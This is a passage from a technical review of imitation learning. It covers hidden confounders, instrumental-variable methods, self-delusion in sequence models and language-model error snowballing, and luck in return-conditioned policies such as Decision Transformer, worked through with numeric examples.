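| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

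The figures are success rates. Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn also exclude the misleading sensor, but they learn from the imitator's own attempts as well as from the demonstrations. This helps in long mazes, where a behavior-cloned agent drifts off the demonstrated path and cannot get back.

The zeros arise because the wind changed between training and testing. Under the training wind, agents that used the compass did about as well as those that didn't, and sometimes better, so testing under that wind would not have revealed the fault. The experiment is therefore better evidence for leaving out a misleading sensor than for overcoming missing information. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that the full imitability condition fails when the direction is hidden, and they attribute the good results to the useful information in the remaining sensors. In the large humanoid maze, the difference between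 the two kinds of cloning is within the margin of error.

### What a history can reveal

Despite these impossibility results, engineers have trained walking robots and self-driving cars to imitate programs that had access to more information, and the imitators performed well. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) explains this success by noting that a hidden fact may affect what happens later, so an imitator that remembers earlier observations can infer the fact and then act as the demonstrator would.

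Their simplest example has five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The demonstrator knows which one, but the learner only sees a plus or a minus sign after each pull, and the sign is sometimes wrong. If the sign is wrong 20% of the time, a plus on the first pull raises the probability that this lever is correct from 20% to 50%. A second plus on the same lever raises it to 80%, and a third to 94%. The learner starts out guessing and ends up choosing nearly as well as the demonstrator.

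Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner can match the demonstrator's average reward over a long episode if the hidden fact stays fixed, the observations eventually reveal it, and the learner can recover from early mistakes. The proof covers methods that train on histories produced by the learner's own actions, as DAgger does. In the lever task, such a method matched the demonstrator wherever the signs carried any information. A learner trained only on the demonstrator's histories sometimes repeated its first guess for 2,000 steps because it treated its own pulls as the demonstrator's, an error the next section covers.

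History cannot help if the signs are wrong exactly half the time, because such signs carry no information. It also fails when the hidden fact keeps changing and each value affects only one step. In the highway puzzle, the agent cannot tell from past traffic whether the tail light is on now. If a patient receives only one prescription, there are no earlier responses to learn from. Matching the demonstrator's long-run average is also of little use in a short task, where the early guesses make up most of the episode.

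### Noise that nobody sees

The demonstrator may be unaware of a hidden confounder too. Suppose a pilot steers a drone back towards its course by one unit for every metre it has drifted. A gust lasting several seconds pushes the drone to the right and also pushes the steering to the right. In numbers:

present drift = earlier drift + gust

recorded steering = −(present drift) + gust

If the earlier drift and the gust vary independently and by the same amount, a clone that fits steering as a linear function of present drift gets a slope of −0.5 instead of −1, so it corrects half as strongly as the pilot intends. The slope is weaker because a gust that increases the drift also cancels part of the recorded correction. The clone's rule predicts the recorded steering with half the mean squared error of the pilot's own rule, because it partly predicts the gust.

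Economists handle this with an instrumental variable, something that shifts the input but has no other connection to the outcome. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Holidays raise both prices and sales, so higher prices can appear to increase sales in the records. Fuel costs change ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly, so economists can use the price changes that follow fuel costs to measure the real effect of price.

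In imitation learning, the present state is the input and the demonstrator's action is the outcome. A state from before the gust can serve as the instrument, using two regressions:

1. Predict the present drift from the earlier drift. This prediction cannot contain the gust, which had not yet begun.
2. Fit the recorded steering to the predicted drift instead of the actual drift. The slope is now −1, which is the pilot's rule.

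The earlier state is a valid instrument only if it is independent of the present noise, helps to predict the present state, and affects the demonstrator's action only through the present state. An older state is more likely to be independent of the present noise, because correlations in the noise fade over time, but it is also a weaker predictor of the present state.

### Separating knowledge from noise

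An imitator should respond to what the demonstrator knew and ignore noise that nobody intended. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) considers both influences together. In its ticket-pricing example, airline staff know about seasonal demand and special events that are missing from the data. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the final prices, but the staff don't know about these fluctuations when they set the profit margin.

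They write the recorded action as

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + eₜ

where s is the recorded state, u is what only the demonstrator knows, and e is noise with an average of zero. The learner cannot see u, so its best target is the average of π_E(sₜ, uₜ) given the history hₜ. Cloning from the history does not reach this target, because the recent history also helps to predict the noise, and the clone learns to reproduce it.

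They therefore assume that noise now is independent of noise k steps ago. The history up to k steps ago can then serve as the instrument. For the correct policy π_h,

E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

In words, the policy's errors average out to zero whatever the older history was. The algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a model to generate the most recent k steps from the older history. It then trains a policy on the generated histories instead of the recorded ones, so the policy's inputs are no longer correlated with the actual noise. The older history still contains information about u, so the policy can respond to what the demonstrator knew.

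Shao and colleagues prove that the imitation gap is at most

T² × (c × ε × ν + 2δ)

for a task of T steps. The learning error is ε, and ν is larger when the instrument is weaker. The constant c depends on the distribution of the noise, and δ measures how much of the demonstrator's knowledge the history fails to reveal. More data can reduce ε but not δ. The bound is also loose. In a 500-step task where each step earns between 0 and 1, a δ of just 0.001 allows a gap of 500, which is all the reward available.

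The tests of DML-IL used simulated ticket pricing and three simulated robots, Ant, Half Cheetah and Hopper. The robots had to travel at a changing target speed that the demonstrator knew but the data omitted, while noise disturbed their states and actions. Each learner received 40 trajectories of 500 steps. The baselines were plain cloning, cloning with history, and ResiduIL, an earlier method that uses an instrument but no history.

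In ticket pricing, both kinds of cloning scored close to a random policy, so history did not help while the noise remained. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but could not infer the seasonal demand, and earned less than DML-IL. The methods ranked the same way with the robots. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and with 20-step noise in ticket pricing it did about as well as ResiduIL.

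These tasks suited the method. The noise was additive and became fully independent after exactly k steps. Shao and colleagues also rescaled the robots' recorded positions according to the target speed, so that an imitator could infer the speed from the history. The results show that DML-IL works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold.

In a further test, Shao and colleagues gave DML-IL a false assumption by setting the noise duration to values shorter than the actual 10 steps. A score of 1 matches the demonstrator's performance without noise, and a score of 0 matches a random policy's.

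| Duration given to DML-IL | Half Cheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 steps | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 steps | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 steps | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 steps | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 step | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A small mistake about the duration did little harm in Half Cheetah, but the score halved between six steps and five. In ticket pricing, the score fell steadily from the start. A designer who doesn't know the true duration could not tell from the data which pattern applied. Overestimating the duration keeps the instrument valid but weakens it.

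### Testing whether an instrument is valid

Shao and colleagues say that how long a disturbance lasts generally cannot be verified from data. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, claim that it can be under suitable assumptions. Earlier methods used the state one step back as the instrument, which is valid only if each disturbance affects no more than two consecutive actions. Those methods performed much worse when Zeng and colleagues made each disturbance affect three consecutive actions.

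The C2L framework tests past states one at a time. For each candidate state, it finds a policy whose errors average zero at every value of that state, then checks whether the errors are fully independent of it, including in their spread. If the candidate is valid, this policy is the demonstrator's, and its errors pass the check because they contain only noise. If the candidate is invalid, the policy is distorted and its errors still contain part of the present state, which may leave a detectable pattern.

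The pattern does not always appear. Zeng and colleagues prove that if all relationships are linear and all noise is normally distributed, every candidate passes, valid or not, because errors uncorrelated with the candidate are then also independent of it. The test can work in linear systems if some of the noise is non-normal. For non-linear systems, Zeng and colleagues assume that any wrong policy leaves errors that depend on the candidate, which is close to assuming that the test works.

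In experiments on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated robots, C2L eventually identified the right instrument more than 80% of the time for every noise distribution tested, and about 90% of the time on the robots. Its policies also matched the demonstrator's actions more closely and earned more reward than those from plain cloning and the earlier instrumental methods. However, C2L also beat these baselines when there was no confounding, so removing confounding may not explain all of its advantage.

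C2L looks for the duration of the noise, which DML-IL has to be given. However, C2L assumes that the demonstrator acts only on the recorded state, whereas DML-IL allows the demonstrator to have private knowledge. Zeng and colleagues warn that C2L may do worse if the pattern of confounding changes over time.

### Can anyone check these assumptions in human data?

All of these methods depend on a causal graph, a valid instrument, or a limit on how long hidden influences last, none of which the record contains. Kaddour and colleagues say that causal assumptions are often untestable with the available data, and that some may be untestable with any data. Shao also acknowledges that instrumental methods often need strong assumptions that real applications may not satisfy.

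The difficulty is greatest for large collections of human behaviour, such as recordings of thousands of people driving. To apply the graphical criterion, someone would have to list what each driver noticed and knew, and decide which of those things affect the outcome other than through the driving. To use an earlier state as an instrument, someone would have to know how long each disturbance lasts. Zeng and colleagues name driver fatigue as a confounder, and fatigue can last for an entire journey, leaving no earlier moment free of it. Their method and DML-IL also assume that noise simply adds to the action. Shao and colleagues say this rules out many uses in healthcare, where confounding is typically non-linear.

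The remedies conflict, because history helps when a hidden influence lasts, while an instrument needs the influence to fade. DML-IL uses both, so it would treat any influence that lasts much longer than k steps as part of the demonstrator's knowledge. For example, a driver's familiarity with a road and a driver's tiredness both last for a whole journey, so the method would copy the effects of both. Telling them apart requires knowledge about drivers that is not in the recorded trajectories.

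The objection is weaker in engineered systems. If the demonstrator is a program trained in simulation, its designers know exactly which variables it received and which the imitator lacks. They may also know enough about the physics to bound how long a disturbance lasts. Shao and colleagues give wind acting on a drone as an example where assuming additive noise is reasonable.

A designer can also use the graphical criterion to spot problems without a complete graph. If the designer knows that an unrecorded variable directly affects both the action and the reward, no observed variable can block that path, and cloning has no general guarantee. Recording the missing variable is the most dependable response, but this is seldom possible with an existing archive, such as a collection of answers stored without the reasoning behind them.

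For such archives, learning from history needs the least outside knowledge, because nobody has to name the hidden variable or draw a causal graph. However, the variable must persist and affect what the learner sees. A person's goal or expertise may meet both conditions over a long trajectory, but a fact that the person used once and never mentioned meets neither.

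## Self-delusion, or treating one's own actions as evidence

A learner can use a history to infer a hidden fact, but once it starts to act, that history includes its own actions. A demonstrator's actions are evidence of what the demonstrator knew, but the learner chose its own actions without that knowledge, so they add nothing to what it had already observed. Self-delusion, also called auto-suggestive delusion, is the error of treating both kinds of action as evidence of the hidden fact. It explains why some learners in Swamy and colleagues' lever task repeated their first guess for 2,000 steps.

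Ortega and Braun pointed out the problem in 2010. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) applies it to sequence models and explains it with a game.

### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. A demonstrator knows which box holds the prize and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside, but not what the demonstrator knew. It correctly learns that the demonstrator opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

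Now the model has to choose. It has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then predicts the contents by conditioning on its own choice, it gets

P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1

It would have been equally certain after picking box 2. Treating the choice as an intervention gives the right answer, which averages over the two arrangements:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

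Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the agent observes afterwards. The two ways of updating the probability of θ are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The two lines differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that a demonstrator who knew θ would take action a. That factor belongs in the calculation when a demonstrator acted, because the choice reveals something about θ. When the model acted, the factor counts evidence that doesn't exist.

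The false certainty does no harm in this game, which ends after one choice. It matters when the agent has to choose again.

### One losing pull

Ortega and colleagues' second example is a bandit, a game with five levers, or arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The imitator knows all these figures but not which arm is best, so it starts by giving each arm a probability of 0.2 of being the best.

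Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The correct update multiplies arm 3's probability of 0.2 by 0.25, the chance of losing on the best arm, and multiplies every other arm's 0.2 by 0.75. After rescaling, arm 3 has a probability of 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08. An imitator that conditions on its own pull also multiplies by P(a | θ), which is 0.6 if arm 3 is best and 0.1 if another arm is. Arm 3 then has a probability of 0.03/0.09, or about 0.33.

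| Treatment of the agent's own pull | Before the pull | After a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence (conditioning) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| As an intervention (correct) | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

So the loss makes arm 3 look better. An onlooker who watched the demonstrator lose on arm 3 would be right to arrive at 0.33, since the demonstrator usually pulls the best arm. The imitator makes the same calculation about its own pull, which it chose without knowing which arm was best.

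The error also compounds. When the agent conditions on its own pull, it multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is best, relative to any other arm, by 6. It then multiplies them by 3 for a win or by ⅓ for a loss, so every losing pull doubles the odds. The effect is weaker when the demonstrator is less skilled. If the demonstrator pulled the best arm only 30% of the time and each of the others 17.5%, the multiplier for a pull would be 1.7 instead of 6, and a loss would lower the probability that arm 3 is best to 0.125.

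Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of twenty pulls for each treatment, with arm 1 as the best arm. When the agent conditioned on its own actions, it settled on arm 1 in one run. In another, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won only five rewards, and in the third it pulled arm 2 fourteen times and arm 1 once. When the agent treated its actions as interventions, in every run it tried several arms and then pulled arm 1 in at least eight of the last ten rounds. These six runs only illustrate the effect, but they match the arithmetic's predictions.

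The correct procedure is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for bandits. The agent draws one possible value of θ from its current probabilities, does what the demonstrator would do if that value were true, and updates the probabilities using only the result. It keeps exploring because it still occasionally draws an arm with a modest probability. Under broad conditions, the agent's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's, which in this bandit includes pulling a worse arm 40% of the time.

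### Counterfactual teaching

The calculation above needs P(o | θ, a), and so a model of how the hidden fact affects results. A neural network trained on trajectories has no separate component for this. Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure that gets the right answer without one:

1. Draw a task at random, and tell the demonstrator but not the agent what θ is.
2. The agent predicts the demonstrator's next action as a set of probabilities, and draws its own action from them.
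3. The demonstrator reveals what he or she would do at this point, and training penalises the agent for having given that action a low probability.
4. The agent's own action takes effect, and the action and its result enter the history. The demonstrator's answer does not.

This method is called counterfactual teaching because the agent learns from an action that nobody took. It works because the agent chose every action in the history without knowing θ, so the network doesn't learn to treat those actions as evidence about θ. In the bandit, arm 3 is the best arm in about 8% of the training episodes in which the agent started by pulling it and lost. The demonstrator recommends pulling it again about 14% of the time in these episodes, and the network learns that probability. In recordings of the demonstrator, arm 3 is the best arm in a third of the episodes that begin with a loss on it, and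 the demonstrator pulls it again 27% of the time.

DAgger also relies on a demonstrator's labels, but Ortega and colleagues note that its benefit shrinks as the learner's predictions improve. Self-delusion remains even if the learner predicts the demonstrator perfectly, so in their setting the labels are necessary no matter how large the network or dataset is.

The demonstrator has to be available during training, know θ, and respond to histories that the agent produced, so a fixed set of recordings can't replace it. If the demonstrator first pulled arm 1 in a recording but the agent pulls arm 3, the recording doesn't show what reward arm 3 would have given or what the demonstrator would have done next. Switching to a recording that starts with arm 3 would bring back the evidence that the procedure is meant to remove, because arm 3 is the best arm in 60% of those recordings but in only 20%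 of the cases where an agent pulls it blindly.

More recordings would not change the 60%. Deleting the agent's actions from its history would remove the false evidence, but the agent would no longer know which arm had produced each reward. Ortega and colleagues therefore left imitation from fixed demonstrations as an open problem. They say a solution needs assumptions about what the hidden variable might be.

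### Retraining on what really followed

An agent can also lose the false belief without a demonstrator if it acts, records the real results and trains on them. After opening boxes at random a thousand times, a model would have about 500 prizes and 500 frogs in its new record, and would learn to predict a prize half the time. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, prove that this works in general. The original model learns

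P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ | a), summed over θ

where P(θ | a) reflects when demonstrators chose action a. In the new record the actions are independent of θ, so P(θ) takes the place of P(θ | a), and the result is the back-door adjustment. The hidden fact has to vary from one attempt to the next just as it will when the agent is in use, and the record has to show what the environment really did. Ortega and colleagues warn that text which a language model generates and which then joins its training data, with nothing to check it, would only confirm the model's errors.

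Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The player flips one switch per turn, and the lock opens when all the switches match a secret code. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the other five changed at random. The demonstrators always knew the whole code. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on the demonstrators' games, then retrained it on its own attempts, labelling the unsuccessful ones as failures.

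They measured self-delusion as the KL divergence between the model's prediction that the lock would open and the true probability. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A model that was certain of success when the true chance was 25% would score 1.386.

| Model | Delusion measure | Games in which the lock opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
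| Then retrained on its own attempts | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Trained on random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining removed most of the false belief but hardly changed the success rate. The model had learned the ten fixed digits from the demonstrations, so it did much better than the model trained on random play. It could not learn the other five because they were different in every game. Flipping each of those five switches once tries six of their 32 possible settings, which would open the lock 19% of the time by luck. Neither the original nor the retrained model did better than that. A more accurate estimate of its chances could still help a model that was allowed to keep trying, since the original model predicted success after the moves that had been enough for the demonstrators.

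### One problem or two?

Ortega and colleagues call θ a confounder and correct for it with the back-door adjustment, but they say in a footnote that self-delusion is unrelated to observational confounding. Douglas and colleagues call self-delusion "observational confounding" and say that Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim had already described the same problem in imitation learning. Kaddour and colleagues also present θ as a confounder of the action and its outcome.

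The mathematics supports Douglas and colleagues, because the hidden fact influences both the demonstrator's action and the result, as severity does in the hospital example. The footnote cites work on misleading features in observations, so it may be meant only to distinguish self-delusion from problems like the brake light, where the learner could see the true cause.

Distinguishing self-delusion from missing information is still useful in practice. In the highway example, an imitator that can't see the tail light has no way to make up for it. In the bandit, the imitator also lacks a fact that the demonstrator had, but it can learn that fact from the rewards if it leaves out P(a | θ). The missing information causes its first bad guess, and self-delusion keeps it from finding out that the guess was bad. Retraining on the padlock fixed the self-delusion but not the missing information.

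### When a language model reads its own text

A language model learns from text by people who usually knew more than they wrote down. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the model treats its own tokens like the text it learned from, it will continue as though an informed author had written them.

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Suppose the model had narrowed the author down to ten equally likely names, and that people who name an author in writing are right 95% of the time. Once "Maxwell" is in the text, conditioning on it raises the probability that Maxwell is the author from 10% to 95%. The rest of the answer may then describe Maxwell's other work with full confidence. If the model instead treated its guess as an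 intervention, the probability would stay at 10%.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, none of which a model can reliably answer in a single step. Both models nearly always began their answers with "yes" or "no". ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 17%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. In one case GPT-4 stated that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745.

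Zhang and colleagues then started a new session and asked the same model about the false claim by itself, for example whether 13 is a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these errors. The pattern fits self-delusion well. A person who writes that a number is not prime has normally found a factor, so a model that treats its own answer as the same kind of evidence would go on to supply one. The pattern would also fit a simpler tendency to produce text that agrees with what came before, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

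When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before answering, the error rate fell to zero on the questions about senators, at most 10% on those about primes, and at most 30% on those about flights. But in 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong, it made claims that it would reject if asked about them separately. These claims now followed from an early mistake in the reasoning instead of a hasty "yes" or "no".

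### Tests on newer models

The most direct test comes from Google DeepMind. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and recorded the probability it gave to each. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". In some trials they gave it no new information. In those trials, its confidence in the first answer should have been the same whether or not the answer was visible, since the answer came from what the model had already learned.

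When the answer was hidden, the model's confidence was too high by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. When the answer was visible, its confidence was too high by 21 percentage points, and the model never changed its answer. Over all trials, including those with advice from a supposed second model, it changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when the answers were visible.

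The factor P(a | θ) predicts this, but a preference for consistency would too. General stubbornness does not explain the results, since the model also overreacted to advice that contradicted it. When its first answer was hidden, the model changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as the advice's stated accuracy justified.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's past errors lead to new ones. The model received a list of words with a number for each, and on every turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

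The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Errors hurt even very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect when the history was correct, so length alone wasn't the cause. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models can still do a simpler task, adding one to a counter at each step, under conditions where they fail at this one.

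Sinha and colleagues' result would count as self-delusion only if the hidden fact is what kind of author is writing. The total is not hidden, because the model can see both the list and the words. But a page full of wrong sums suggests a careless author, and a model that predicts what such an author would write will make more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues similarly describe a drift towards a personality that makes errors. Predictor-policy incoherence, covered in a later section, also involves uncertainty about who is acting, but it concerns future actions.

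*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how often one unsupported factual claim follows another in longer answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models snowball faster. But as model size increased, the rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%, which implies that the rate after an unsupported one also fell, from about 80% to about 50%. The ratio rose because the rate after an unsupported claim fell less. The comparison covers only answers that mix supported and unsupported claims, which partly controls for hard topics, though neighbouring claims in one answer may still be about the same obscure detail. The paper is a single-author preprint.

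Bandit games are the closest tests to Ortega and colleagues' own example, and larger models seem to do better in them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that Gemma2 2B tended to repeat whichever action was most frequent in its context, even when that action gave low rewards. Gemma2 27B mostly avoided this and became less certain of an action the more often it was repeated, though it settled too early on the best arm it had tried. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek with two arms. When both arms gave rewards equally often, the models almost always started with the same one and stayed with it after early wins. When one arm was better, they converged on it. Staying with an arm because it has given rewards may be hasty, but it is still learning from rewards, whereas a self-deluded agent would also become more confident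 after losses.

### What can weaken the effect

Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that self-delusion hardly matters when observations reveal the hidden fact. If the best arm in their bandit paid 99% of the time and the others 1%, a single loss would lower the probability that the pulled arm is the best one to 1.5%, even for an agent that treated its pull as evidence. The correct probability is 0.3%, and either figure would make the agent try another arm. Similarly, a language model that runs its code can use the error message to correct itself, but one that writes a long biography without looking anything up gets no such correction.

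Kumaran and colleagues' results are consistent with this reply. In one test they asked a model which of two numbers was even, a question it could always answer, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, so it probably doesn't just copy whatever answer it sees. Sinha and colleagues' sums are harder to reconcile with this reply, because the context contained everything the models needed and their past errors still made them perform worse.

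Chat systems also mark which text came from the user and which from the model, so a model could in principle learn to discount its own text as evidence. Ortega and colleagues recommend something similar, treating a token and its self-generated version as different symbols. But the marker only identifies the speaker. A model trained on transcripts of people talking would learn that each speaker knew things, and would apply that to its own turns. To learn that its own guesses are only guesses, it needs training on text it generated, with feedback from someone or something that knows the facts.

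The evidence suggests that models distinguish their own text from outside text and treat their own as more reliable. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors in a model's own output and in outside text. Models often corrected the outside error but missed their own. The rate of such misses was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for 14 open models without built-in reasoning. Part of the benchmark uses errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. This sets the models' score on their own errors to zero in that part, so its rates overstate the problem.

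Plain self-delusion, in which the model treats all text alike, would not produce this difference. The difference could arise if the model treats its own turns as written by one author with settled views, because a person's earlier statements predict what that person will say next better than they predict what others will say. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests instead that the cause is training data in which writers seldom correct themselves. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made the models more likely to correct it, so they already had the ability but were not using it.

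If a model has the ability to correct its own mistakes, training can bring it out. Zhang and colleagues had suggested training on text in which a wrong answer is followed by an admission and a correction. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts is broader, because it exposes the model to its own mistakes and gives more reward when the model recovers from them. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 models that reason before answering kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the models worked out each turn afresh, without seeing their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing the earlier history helped ordinary models too, while telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. *Cross-Context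 Review* proposes a related fix, having a model review its work in a new session where it looks like someone else's, but did not measure whether this removes the blind spot.

Reasoning models can still be influenced by their own text. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, favoured an answer that it could see was its own. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how another reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, chooses its moves in a small maze. The model saw the whole maze and none of its earlier moves, so the study doesn't test self-delusion. However, the researchers also inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that endorsed its second-choice move. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its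 preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Text that appears as the model's own reasoning can therefore outweigh what the model sees in the maze, although the researchers wrote this text, and the model might give less weight to a sentence it had produced itself.

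## Luck, and why asking for a high return can select bad actions

An agent that chooses which recorded actions to copy by how each attempt turned out can learn the wrong thing, even if it has all the information the demonstrator had and never misreads its own actions. A good result can come from a good action or from a bad action and some luck, so an agent that imitates only the attempts with good results will copy both kinds of action.

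### Asking a sequence model for a return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned reinforcement learning into a prediction problem for a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. For each step of a recorded trajectory, the network receives the return-to-go (the total reward from that step to the end of the trajectory), the state and the action, in that order. It learns to predict each action from everything before it in the sequence.

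Suppose a recorded attempt earned rewards of 2, 0 and 3. Its returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3. In training, these numbers are computed from the recorded rewards. When the agent acts for itself, its future rewards are unknown, so the user enters a desired return, such as 5, as the first return-to-go. The network predicts an action and the agent carries it out. If the agent receives a reward of 2, the target for the next step falls to 3.

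The network learns which actions tended to come before which returns, but it never estimates how good an action is. It is trained with ordinary supervised learning, which is usually more stable than reinforcement learning. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, trace the idea to upside-down reinforcement learning, in which agents learned from their own trials and the policy took the desired return as an input instead of maximising it. Asking a language model for expert work is a looser request of the same kind, and a later section examines it.

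### Two gambles and a safe action

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a one-step game with three possible actions to show how asking for a high return can go wrong.

| Action | Payoff | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| Small gamble | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| Safe action | Always 1 | 1 |

The players in the record chose at random, taking each action a third of the time, so the behaviour policy's average payoff is −2.17.

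Now train a return-conditioned policy on this record and ask it for a return of 1. In 600 recorded plays, 200 players took the small gamble and 100 of them received 1. All 200 players who took the safe action also received 1, and the large gamble never pays that amount. The small gamble therefore accounts for 100 of the 300 plays that returned 1, and the policy learns to take it a third of the time. But when the policy gambles, it loses half the time, so its true average is

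⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17

The other targets do worse.

| Target return | What the policy does | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always the large gamble | −5 |
| 1 | Small gamble ⅓, safe action ⅔ | −0.17 |
| −6 | Always the small gamble | −2.5 |
| −15 | Always the large gamble | −5 |
| None (plain cloning) | Each action ⅓ | −2.17 |

Asking for the best return has the same effect as asking for the worst, because only the large gamble produces either return. A clone not conditioned on returns would lose less than half as much. None of the four targets makes the policy take the safe action every time.

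Brandfonbrener and colleagues give the general formula. If β is the behaviour policy, a policy that has learned the record perfectly and receives a target return R takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

The policy starts from how often the recorded players took each action, then gives more weight to actions that were more likely to produce exactly R. Because the formula includes an action's popularity but not its average payoff, the policy can retain bad habits from the record. If 90% of the players had taken the small gamble and the other 10% the safe action, a policy asked for a return of 1 would gamble 82% of the time.

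### Why more data does not help

More data would not fix the policy's mistake in the gambling game. In 600 million plays, the small gamble would still make up a third of those that returned 1, so a larger record only brings the policy closer to gambling exactly a third of the time. Paster and colleagues varied the amount of training data in an experiment, and the return-conditioned agent did not improve with more.

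Hidden confounding isn't the cause either, because the players chose at random. Each action's average payoff in the record therefore equals its average under an intervention, and comparing these averages would show that the safe action is best.

The trouble begins with the selection. A payoff depends on the action and on the machine's luck, which are independent of each other. Once the payoff is known, they become associated, just as the robot's direction and the wind became associated once the compass reading was known. If a player took the small gamble and received 1, the machine must have paid out:

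P(win | small gamble) = ½

P(win | small gamble, return = 1) = 1

The small gamble therefore never loses in the selected plays. If it never lost in the actual game, choosing it a third of the time would be harmless.

Paster and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let z be a goal that some recorded trajectories achieved, such as a particular return, and suppose the policy has learned the record's probabilities exactly. When the policy aims for z, it reaches z every time if and only if, at every step,

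P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

Learning that a trajectory achieved the goal must not change the probability of how the environment responded to the actions. In the gambling game, a return of 1 fails this test even though the safe action always achieves it, because the selected plays also include small gambles that won.

In a fully deterministic environment, every goal passes this test, because the state and action determine what happens next and learning the return cannot change the odds. Early tests of decision transformers did not reveal this fault because they mainly used Atari games and simulated walking robots, where chance plays little part and an agent can do well by repeating a sequence of actions that worked before. Paster and colleagues expect trouble in tasks such as driving, conversation or navigating an unfamiliar place. These tasks may be random, or may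 look random to an agent that cannot observe everything that matters, such as another driver's intentions.

### Conditions for finding the best policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning does come close to the best policy under three conditions:

1. The target return occurs in the record with probability at least α from every starting state.
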